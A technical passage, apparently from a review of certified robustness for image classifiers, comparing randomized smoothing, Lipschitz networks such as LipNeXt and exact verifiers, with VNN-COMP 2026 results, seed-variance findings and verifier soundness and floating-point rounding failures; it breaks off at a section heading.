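Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class appears. A standard statistical formula turns the count into a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α (they use α = 0.001). If the bound is ½ or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, the bound replaces p in the radius formula.

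| Copies that agree, out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.3σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

The last row shows the largest radius any network can get with 100,000 copies, which is 3.8σ. Even when all the copies agree, f might give another answer on rare copies that weren't sampled. The lower bound on p is therefore 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, because with any smaller p the chance of 100,000 agreeing answers would be below 0.001. The 3.8σ limit applies even to a network that gives the same answer to every input. Using a million copies raises it only to about 4.3σ.

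Larger radii therefore need more noise, which hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, they certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, and the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at radius 3, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one value, or of 8 steps in each of about 1,000 values.

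The formula holds for any f, but the radii are useful only if f classifies noisy inputs accurately. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. At radius 0.5, smoothing certified 0.8% of test images for a network with ordinary training and 41.4% for one trained on images with added noise. Another remedy is to remove the noise with a separate model before classification. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certified 51.6% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 with this method, using 10,000 noisy copies per image.

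### A guarantee for a different classifier

The certificate covers g, not the original network f. Even when the certified radius at x is large, f may have an adversarial example very close to x, because a small region of misclassified inputs hardly affects the vote. A developer who certifies g but deploys f therefore has no guarantee for f.

The product must instead classify by a vote over a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues found that a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the result was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can also push the vote close to even and cause an abstention, although the certificate makes a changed answer very unlikely.

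It also holds only with the stated confidence. For each input, the chance that the random noise produces a false certificate is at most 0.1%, so 10,000 certificates might include about ten false ones. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even this rate too high for security-critical uses and say that reducing it takes significantly more noisy copies. The formula suggests that the extra computation is modest. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it.

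The basic computing time is a bigger obstacle. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations of smoothing have therefore used at most 1,000 test images.

### Why smoothing struggles with l∞ regions

The corners of an l∞ region of radius ε lie at l2 distance ε√n from its centre, where n is the number of input values. An l2 certificate has to reach the corners to cover the whole region. For the common radius of 8/255, this requires:

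| Colour image | Input values | l2 radius needed | Smallest σ, at the 3.8σ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

Input values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 3.2 would completely obscure the larger image. Conversely, an l2 radius of 0.5 on that image covers an l∞ radius of only 0.0013, about a third of a brightness step.

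Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* with a classifier that depends only on the sum of its n input values. Independent noise mostly cancels out in the sum, so its effect grows only with √n, while an attacker who moves every value by ε in the same direction shifts the sum by nε. The largest l∞ radius that smoothing can certify for all classifiers with the same class probabilities therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the distribution of the independent noise.

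*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for any noise that works with every base classifier. The variance of that noise must grow in proportion to n on 99% of the values. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Gaussian noise is as good as any other in this respect, up to a constant factor. Collecting more information about f could give larger radii, but one method that does this is 100 times slower. Smoothing is therefore not a practical substitute for a verifier when the claim concerns ℓ∞ robustness on full-size photographs.

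### Lipschitz certificates

Smoothing works because it limits how fast a score can change. Cohen and colleagues point to a later proof that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. A Lipschitz certificate uses a similar limit on the network's own scores, so it needs no noise. A network f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

where f(x) is the list of class scores and both distances are l2. If an attacker moves the input by r, the list of scores moves by at most L × r. The most efficient way to change the answer is to lower the top score and raise a rival's score by the same amount a. This reduces the margin by 2a and moves the list of scores by √(a² + a²) = √2 × a. A movement of L × r can therefore reduce the margin by at most √2 × L × r, so the answer cannot change within

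R = margin(x) / (√2 × L)

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. One run of the network gives the margin, and one division then gives the radius. The guarantee is deterministic and applies to the network itself.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) sets out the usual method for finding L. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it does not increase the bound. Multiplying the operator norms of all the layers therefore gives a valid L for the whole network. Tobler and colleagues compute such bounds once, after training, and then need only a comparison for each pair of scores. They replace the general factor √2 with a value for each pair of classes,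 calculated from the difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer. They also found programming and rounding errors in an earlier certifier that caused it to certify non-robust outputs.

In the small network from the worked example, the hidden layer stretches vectors by a factor of at most √2, and so does the step from the hidden values to the margin, so the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Since the margin is 2.5 at the centre, the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25. This is the largest possible radius, because the margin reaches zero at the input (1.25, 0). But the corners of the square are at distance 1.41, so the Lipschitz certificate does not cover the whole square, which branch and bound proved robust.

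On an ordinary deep network, the product of the norms is usually far too large. If each of 32 layers can stretch some vector by a factor of 1.5, the product is over 400,000 and the certified radius is practically zero. The true constant may be much smaller, since successive layers may stretch different directions the most. Designers therefore use layers with a constant of 1. Many multiply by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing any distance. The product is then 1 at any depth, and designers can train the network mainly to increase the margin, as in other forms of certified training.

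### LipNeXt

Until recently, most networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters (adjustable weights), and larger ones gained little. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost of keeping matrices orthogonal during training. Their design, LipNeXt, has up to 2 billion parameters and combines four components, none of which can increase the distance between two inputs:

- Orthogonal matrices mix the features at each position in the image. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, which the program approximates with a few matrix multiplications. Once per pass through the training data, it replaces the matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.
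- Spatial shifts pass information between neighbouring positions by moving a quarter of the features one step up, down, left or right. Image networks normally use convolutions, which take weighted sums of neighbouring values. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single feature preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign.
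- The activation function replaces three quarters of the features with their absolute values and leaves the rest unchanged.
- The final pooling step takes the square root of the sum of squares of each feature over all positions.

The shifts matter a great deal. Without them, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The main results, in percent of test images, are:

| Test images | Parameters | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
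|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, extra synthetic training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for the small radius | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
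| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

LipNeXt's gain over earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet is clearest at radius 1, where the previous figure was 14.2%. At radius 36/255, an earlier network with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7%, although unlike LipNeXt it was trained partly on synthetic images.

Larger networks do not always get better certificates. On CIFAR-10 without the extra synthetic images, a version with 64 million parameters certified 45.9% at 108/255, more than the version with 256 million. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting, in which the larger network fits its training images too closely, and they added the synthetic images to counter it.

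These radii are small. An l2 radius of 36/255 allows one value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values to change by 0.65 steps each. An l2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest in the CIFAR-10 results, would be needed to cover the usual l∞ region of 8/255.

### Comparison with exact proof

| | Exact proof | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
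| Guarantee for each input | Certain | Holds with set confidence, often 99.9% | Certain |
| Classifier it covers | The network itself | The smoothed classifier, which the product must run by voting | The network itself, if its design keeps L small |
| Usual distance | l∞ | l2 | l2 |
| Cost per input | From under a second to hours, sometimes without a result | 1,000 to 100,000 runs of the network | One run |
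| Reason it may fail on a robust input | The time runs out | Noise confuses the base classifier, or the sample is too small | The bound on L is too loose |

On ImageNet, smoothing still certifies more images than the Lipschitz method. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.1% of images at radius 0.14 using a smoothed standard network and 2,000 runs per image, while LipNeXt certified 41.2% with one run per image. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% in 2019, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. But the Lipschitz method provides certainty and needs less computation, which explains the interest in reducing the computation smoothing requires.

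### Replacing the vote with a formula

Lin and colleagues treat the network as approximately linear near the input and calculate how noise would spread its scores. They then draw 100,000 samples from a simple probability distribution that approximates the result, instead of running the network on noisy copies of the input. This reduced the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, the time for a compact CIFAR-10 network fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

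However, the confidence level covers only the random error in sampling from the approximate distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real response to noise. Lin and colleagues prove that part of this difference is small when noise hardly changes the scores, but their bound contains an unknown constant, so it cannot be used to correct the radius.

Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that their approximation can differ greatly from ordinary smoothing. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified only 8.4% of images at radius 0, meaning that the correct class had a clear majority on only those images. The approximate method certified 85.4% for the same type of network and the same σ. If the approximation were accurate, the two percentages would be close, so the approximate radii probably do not hold for the smoothed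 classifier that Cohen and colleagues defined, although Lin and colleagues present the higher percentage as stronger robustness.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Other methods reduce computation by allowing errors on a limited share of inputs. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the noisy vote from a single run on the clean image. The surrogate may overestimate the top-class probability, so they subtract a fixed correction before computing the radius. They choose the correction by comparing the surrogate's predictions with real votes on held-out images, making it large enough that the corrected predictions are too high on only a set share of those images. On four datasets, the method certified 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points fewer images than 10,000-copy voting. Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computing,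 so the method saves computation overall only after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

In that comparison, Park and colleagues set the permitted failure rate at 25% for both methods, but the rate means something different for each. Sampling uses fresh noise each time, so every input has at least a 75% chance of a valid bound. The surrogate always gives the same result for the same input, so its bound for that input is either valid or not. For the surrogate, 75% is the probability of a valid bound for an input drawn at random from the same distribution as the held-out images. An attacker who finds an input with an invalid bound can keep using it.

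Zargarbashi and colleagues use an even simpler test. They add noise once, run the network once, and approve the answer if its score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and check how often the simple test approves images that the certificate rejects. They guarantee that even if an attacker changes every input within the stated radius, on average at most 5% of inputs will both get a changed answer and be approved. To guarantee this, they keep the error rate on clean images lower, at or below 1.6% for radius 0.25 and σ = 0.5.

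At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, correct answers passed this test on 48.5% of images, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. The test used 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the class, instead of 2,000. The gap widens with the radius. At 0.5 the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%, and at 0.75 no answers passed the test.

This saving means that nobody can rely on a particular approval. For CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the full certificate did not support about 6% of approvals. The share was 3.8% for ships but 12% for cats and deer. Some of the images in these unsupported approvals may still be robust, since the full certificate also rejects some robust inputs. The unsupported share was 10–11% for approvals with scores just above the threshold and 0.1% for those in the highest tenth of scores.

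The 5% limit also assumes that the clean inputs in use resemble those that set the threshold. It is an average over possible sets of threshold-setting images, so one unlucky set can produce a higher rate. The limit also does not protect rare classes. If 5% of the signs on a road are stop signs, the test could wrongly approve a changed answer for every stop sign and still meet the limit, as long as it made no other mistakes.

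## How much can be verified today?

On small colour photographs, verifiers can now prove about two thirds of test images robust at an l∞ radius of 2/255 and about a third at 8/255, if the developer trained the network to be verifiable. These figures come from runs over whole test sets. The field's annual competition covers a wider range of networks, but its results are harder to convert into a share of images proved robust.

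### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen verifiers in VNN-COMP 2026, the seventh competition of its kind. The main track had 24 benchmarks with a total of 3,373 instances. An instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. The resulting limits were 20 seconds per instance in the largest benchmark, 100 seconds for photographs from CIFAR-100, and an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. Teams chose between cloud machines of equal cost, and ten teams chose one with a graphics processor.

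Tools earned 10 points for each correct result and lost 150 for each incorrect one, so one error cancelled 15 correct results. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Share of instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
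| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into parts, solved almost half the instances, but about two thirds of its answers were counterexamples. Its results give a rough idea of what a non-expert with modest hardware could achieve.

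The image classifiers in the competition varied greatly in size. The last three columns give the results of α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and small photographs | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Convolutional, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
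| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised, road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGGNet-16 but left 77 of 200 undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGGNet-16 instances allow only one pixel to change, and such a small region leaves few ReLUs that can switch state. Transformers, the design behind most language models, are harder to bound because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks. The proposers had cut these transformers down to two or three layers, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances,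 but its ten incorrect results elsewhere are a reason for caution.

### Why a score is not a measure of coverage

A score compares a tool with other tools, so a tool can get full marks on a benchmark without proving anything, as happened with the road signs. The proposers trained three binarised networks, whose weights are mostly limited to −1 and 1 so that they run on cheap hardware. They chose three images per network and five radii from 1 to 15, apparently in brightness steps. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances and received 100 points, although no tool proved any of the instances robust. For a developer who needs to verify a road-sign classifier, the absence of proofs matters far more than the score.

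The share of instances solved is also a poor guide to how much can be verified, because the benchmark proposers select the instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that CROWN alone could prove robust, which made the benchmarks harder, so SuperSimple proved none of those 400 instances. For the transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded. The remaining images are useful for comparing tools, but they no longer represent the test set.

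One benchmark shows how much the choice of images can affect the share of cases solved. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It solved 95% of the 60,000 cases. Kaulen then chose ten images per network for the competition, deliberately including three that had timed out and three that had taken more than 100 seconds. The same tool solved 63% of the selected cases.

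The regions are also small. The transformer instances use a radius of 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one brightness step. Kaulen's instances use radii of one, two or eight steps.

### Results on whole test sets

Kaulen's full run shows current certified accuracy much more clearly. The six networks come from certified training that mixes attacked inputs with interval bounds, much like CC-IBP. All are seven-layer convolutional networks, some with more features per layer. The table gives percentages of all test images. Every correctly classified image is either proved, refuted or undecided, so the "refuted" column is the percentage correctly classified minus the percentages proved and undecided.

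| Test images and l∞ radius | Network | Correct when unaltered | Proved (certified accuracy) | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 10.92 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 10.76 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 20.36 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 21.82 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 11.04 | 2.36 |
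| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 9.53 | 4.01 |

The network in the top row correctly classifies 8,354 of 10,000 unaltered photographs. The verifier proves for 6,604 of these that no change of up to two brightness steps per pixel value can alter the answer. It finds such a change for 1,092, and the other 658 remain undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

At eight steps, the network correctly classifies only 57% of unaltered photographs, and the verifier proves robustness for about six in ten of those. These percentages are not directly comparable with LipNeXt's, which are for changes measured by l2 distance.

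At 2/255, the verifier is too slow to determine whether the wide network or the standard one is more robust. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but if every undecided image turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Across the six networks, 2,994 images timed out after 1,000 seconds each, or about 35 days of computing without an answer.

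### Learning from a robust teacher

De Palma found that one adversarially trained network withstood a strong set of attacks, with perturbations of up to 2/255, on 73.3% of CIFAR-10 test images. A verifier given 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500.

De Palma's feature-matching method, a form of distillation, uses such a network as the "teacher" and the certifiable network as the "student". Over six training runs at 2/255, the method raised average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.8% to 81.6%. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, certified accuracy at 1/255 rose from 13.6% to 14.1%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, only the gain on unaltered images was clear.

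Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match the final outputs instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − w) × mismatch + w × interval loss

The mismatch measures how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the clean image. The interval loss is the usual penalty based on interval bounds. Ordinary adversarial training rewards a larger margin no matter how large it already is, whereas a teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 9%, the student's target score difference between them is ln(0.90/0.09), or about 2.3. Melis and colleagues suggest this smoother goal may combine better with interval bounds.

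The best results from 2026 are close together. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets:

| Networks | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaulen's, no teacher (better of two) | 66.0 (83.5) | 35.5 (57.2) | 28.4 (41.9) |
| De Palma, matching features | 64.4 (81.6) | 35.1 (55.2) | 27.6 (43.9) |
| AD-CERT, matching outputs | 65.1 (79.2) | 35.8 (53.7) | 28.2 (40.1) |
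| SortNet, a special design from 2022 | 56.9 (67.7) | 40.4 (54.8) | 18.2 (25.7) |

SortNet limits how fast its scores can change with l∞ distance, as LipNeXt does for l2. It is well ahead at the largest radius but well behind at the smaller ones. Among the ReLU networks, the distilled ones have no clear advantage over Kaulen's, which were trained without a teacher.

The choice of settings also affects results more than the choice of training method. When Melis and colleagues reran De Palma's method with their own teacher and the settings they had used for AD-CERT, it certified 59.8% of images at 2/255, compared with 65.2% for AD-CERT. They accept that more tuning might narrow the gap. De Palma tuned settings on the images used for the final evaluation, a common practice in the field that tends to make results look slightly better than they would on new images.

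### The same network with a different random seed

A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, typically determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the choice of seed affects what a verifier can prove.

Le and Cao trained ten networks to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST and ten to classify photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they show frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random seed. All had the same small four-layer design, and training stopped once a network reached 99.4% accuracy on the digits or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They counted an image as robust if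 the network's answer could not change, whether or not that answer was correct.

The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 0.057 percentage points for the digits and 0.198 for the Mars images. The share of images proved robust varied far more:

| Images | l∞ radius | Average share proved (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves of the test set |
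|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The share of inputs proved robust differed by as much as 83 percentage points between two digit networks, partly because this share falls steeply as the radius grows, from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. A network that tolerates changes only 0.001 larger than another may therefore score about 30 points higher at a fixed radius. The networks differ less in the size of change they withstand than the percentages suggest, but the full gap still applies in a safety case that fixes one radius in advance.

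The last column shows whether a network that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50. For the digits it nearly always did, so some seeds produce more robust networks. The Mars results are less clear because, with only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8. The apparent advantage of the best Mars network could be largely due to chance in which images were used to test it.

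### How far the seed result carries over

Le and Cao compare their figures with eleven papers on certified robustness, including the LipNeXt paper. The largest improvements in those papers range from 2 to 10 points. None has a confidence interval, and all are smaller than the highest standard deviation for either set of images. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

That conclusion is too strong, because Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, while the eleven papers mostly concern networks trained for certification. AD-CERT certifies 98.5% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1, about 14 times the radius at which Le and Cao's digit networks averaged 54%. Certified training also seems to give much steadier results. De Palma's six runs at 2/255 had a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24 points, implying a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a point, though those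 runs used all 10,000 test images instead of 100.

Le and Cao describe their work as preliminary and plan to test more seeds, designs and datasets. So far, their study shows that the seed can matter enormously for a small network with ordinary training. Their advice to report the variation between runs also applies to certified training, because several gains in this field are below one point.

### Retraining a verified network

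A local robustness proof no longer applies once a developer retrains the network, and the new network's robustness can differ greatly from the old one's even if the design, data and accuracy are the same. Among Le and Cao's digit networks, the share of inputs proved robust differed by tens of percentage points while accuracy was practically the same, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the difference.

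The developer has to rerun the verifier after every retraining and should decide beforehand what certified accuracy is acceptable. Even with certified training, where certified accuracy is likely to be stable, the new network may be robust on different images from the old one. If a safety case relies on proofs for particular images, each of those images needs a new proof.

Another option is to train several networks and keep the one with the highest certified accuracy. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test images, and that the advantage may disappear on new ones. Certified accuracy will therefore tend to be too high for a network chosen this way. The individual proofs remain valid, because each concerns the chosen network's actual weights. A developer can avoid the inflated figure by choosing the network on one set of images and reporting its certified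 accuracy on another.

Repeating the verification takes time. On one machine that handles one image at a time, the 658 timeouts for Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 would alone take nearly eight days, and the timeouts for the wide version would take almost 17. A team that retrains every week would need several machines, a shorter time limit or fewer test images, and the last two would weaken the evidence.

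## Can a proof be wrong about the deployed classifier?

A verifier can report a proof that does not hold for the deployed classifier. The verifier may have a bug. The proof may describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the actual network rounds the result of nearly every operation. Or the product may run on software or hardware that adds numbers in a different order, or stores them with fewer digits, than the developer assumed. Researchers have found examples of all three failures, although some required a network deliberately built to trigger them.

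### Bugs in verifiers

Verifier bugs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult instance. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be right, or the counterexample may be hard to find. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other entrant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

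Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *SoundnessBench* and provide test networks with known counterexamples that attacks fail to find. They trained 26 small networks on random data with 10 to 75 input values. For each network, they chose ten points inside perturbation regions and trained the network to misclassify them by a narrow margin, while using adversarial training to make it classify other inputs in the same regions correctly. They then ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained, and any verifier that reports a region containing one of them as robust is wrong.

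Zhou and colleagues ran the tests on four verifiers and found bugs in three. When they split on ReLUs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs for all ten instances from two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 instances from two transformers and a network with tanh functions. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it could not handle the transformers.

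α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. The library assumed that each pooling window starts where the previous one ends. When this was not the case, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. A second verifier therefore adds little assurance if it relies on the same library as the first.

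These networks are artificial, so the share of false proofs does not indicate the error rate on ordinary networks. No tool gave a false proof for the 16 networks that had only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs. The errors all involved less common components, which suggests that a developer should test the verifier on the layer types used in the product.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

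Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Proofs credited |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 |

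The middle column includes counterexamples that were missing or did not work, so it is not a count of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Such errors waste a developer's time, but they are less dangerous in a safety case than a false proof.

The count may also miss false proofs. If tools disagree, the organisers reject a reported proof only when another tool supplies a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones, and can report "proved" when it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". Yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded only two errors. For some benchmarks the right answers are known in advance, and the organisers plan to explore using them to score future competitions.

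The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, which in effect enlarged the perturbation region. One tool could then prove the property for the region as stated while another received credit for a counterexample just outside it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region. The organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing trained networks. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is valid and overrides other tools' proofs. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against other tools.

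That middle category exists because the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines. A margin of 0.00005 on the organisers' computer might be just below zero on another. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using one fixed runtime makes results reproducible but cannot settle such borderline cases for every implementation.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but only even numbers just above that, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 has no effect. The result of a three-term sum can therefore depend on the order of the terms:

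| Calculation | 32-bit result | 64-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron may add thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on how the software divides the work among the processor's cores. The order can change from one run to the next.

Rounding can also make a mathematically true property false for the program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid. With real numbers, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.000003 gives 0.93749994.

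Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding errors can invalidate robustness proofs. They found inputs that a verifier had proved robust even though the network classified a nearby input differently. The verifier was complete, so it could certify an input whose true smallest margin was barely above zero, where a tiny error can change the answer.

Incomplete methods underestimate robustness, and this margin may be large enough to cover rounding errors in the deployed classifier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates with exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof that it is correct. The tests used three networks, which classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. A search allowing any 32-bit input found false certificates for every network, but only at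 l2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack restricted to ordinary 8-bit images found none.

The result changed when Murray altered the networks. In the digit network, Murray added one million to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125, and the rounding error remains after the million is cancelled. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the attack found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. The altered clothing and photograph networks had 204 and 370 false certificates. The true numbers may be higher, since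 the attack can miss counterexamples.

The ordinary networks were safe in practice because their rounding errors were tiny compared with the margins. The certifier did not ensure this, since it does not account for rounding and also certified the altered network.

### When the product computes differently

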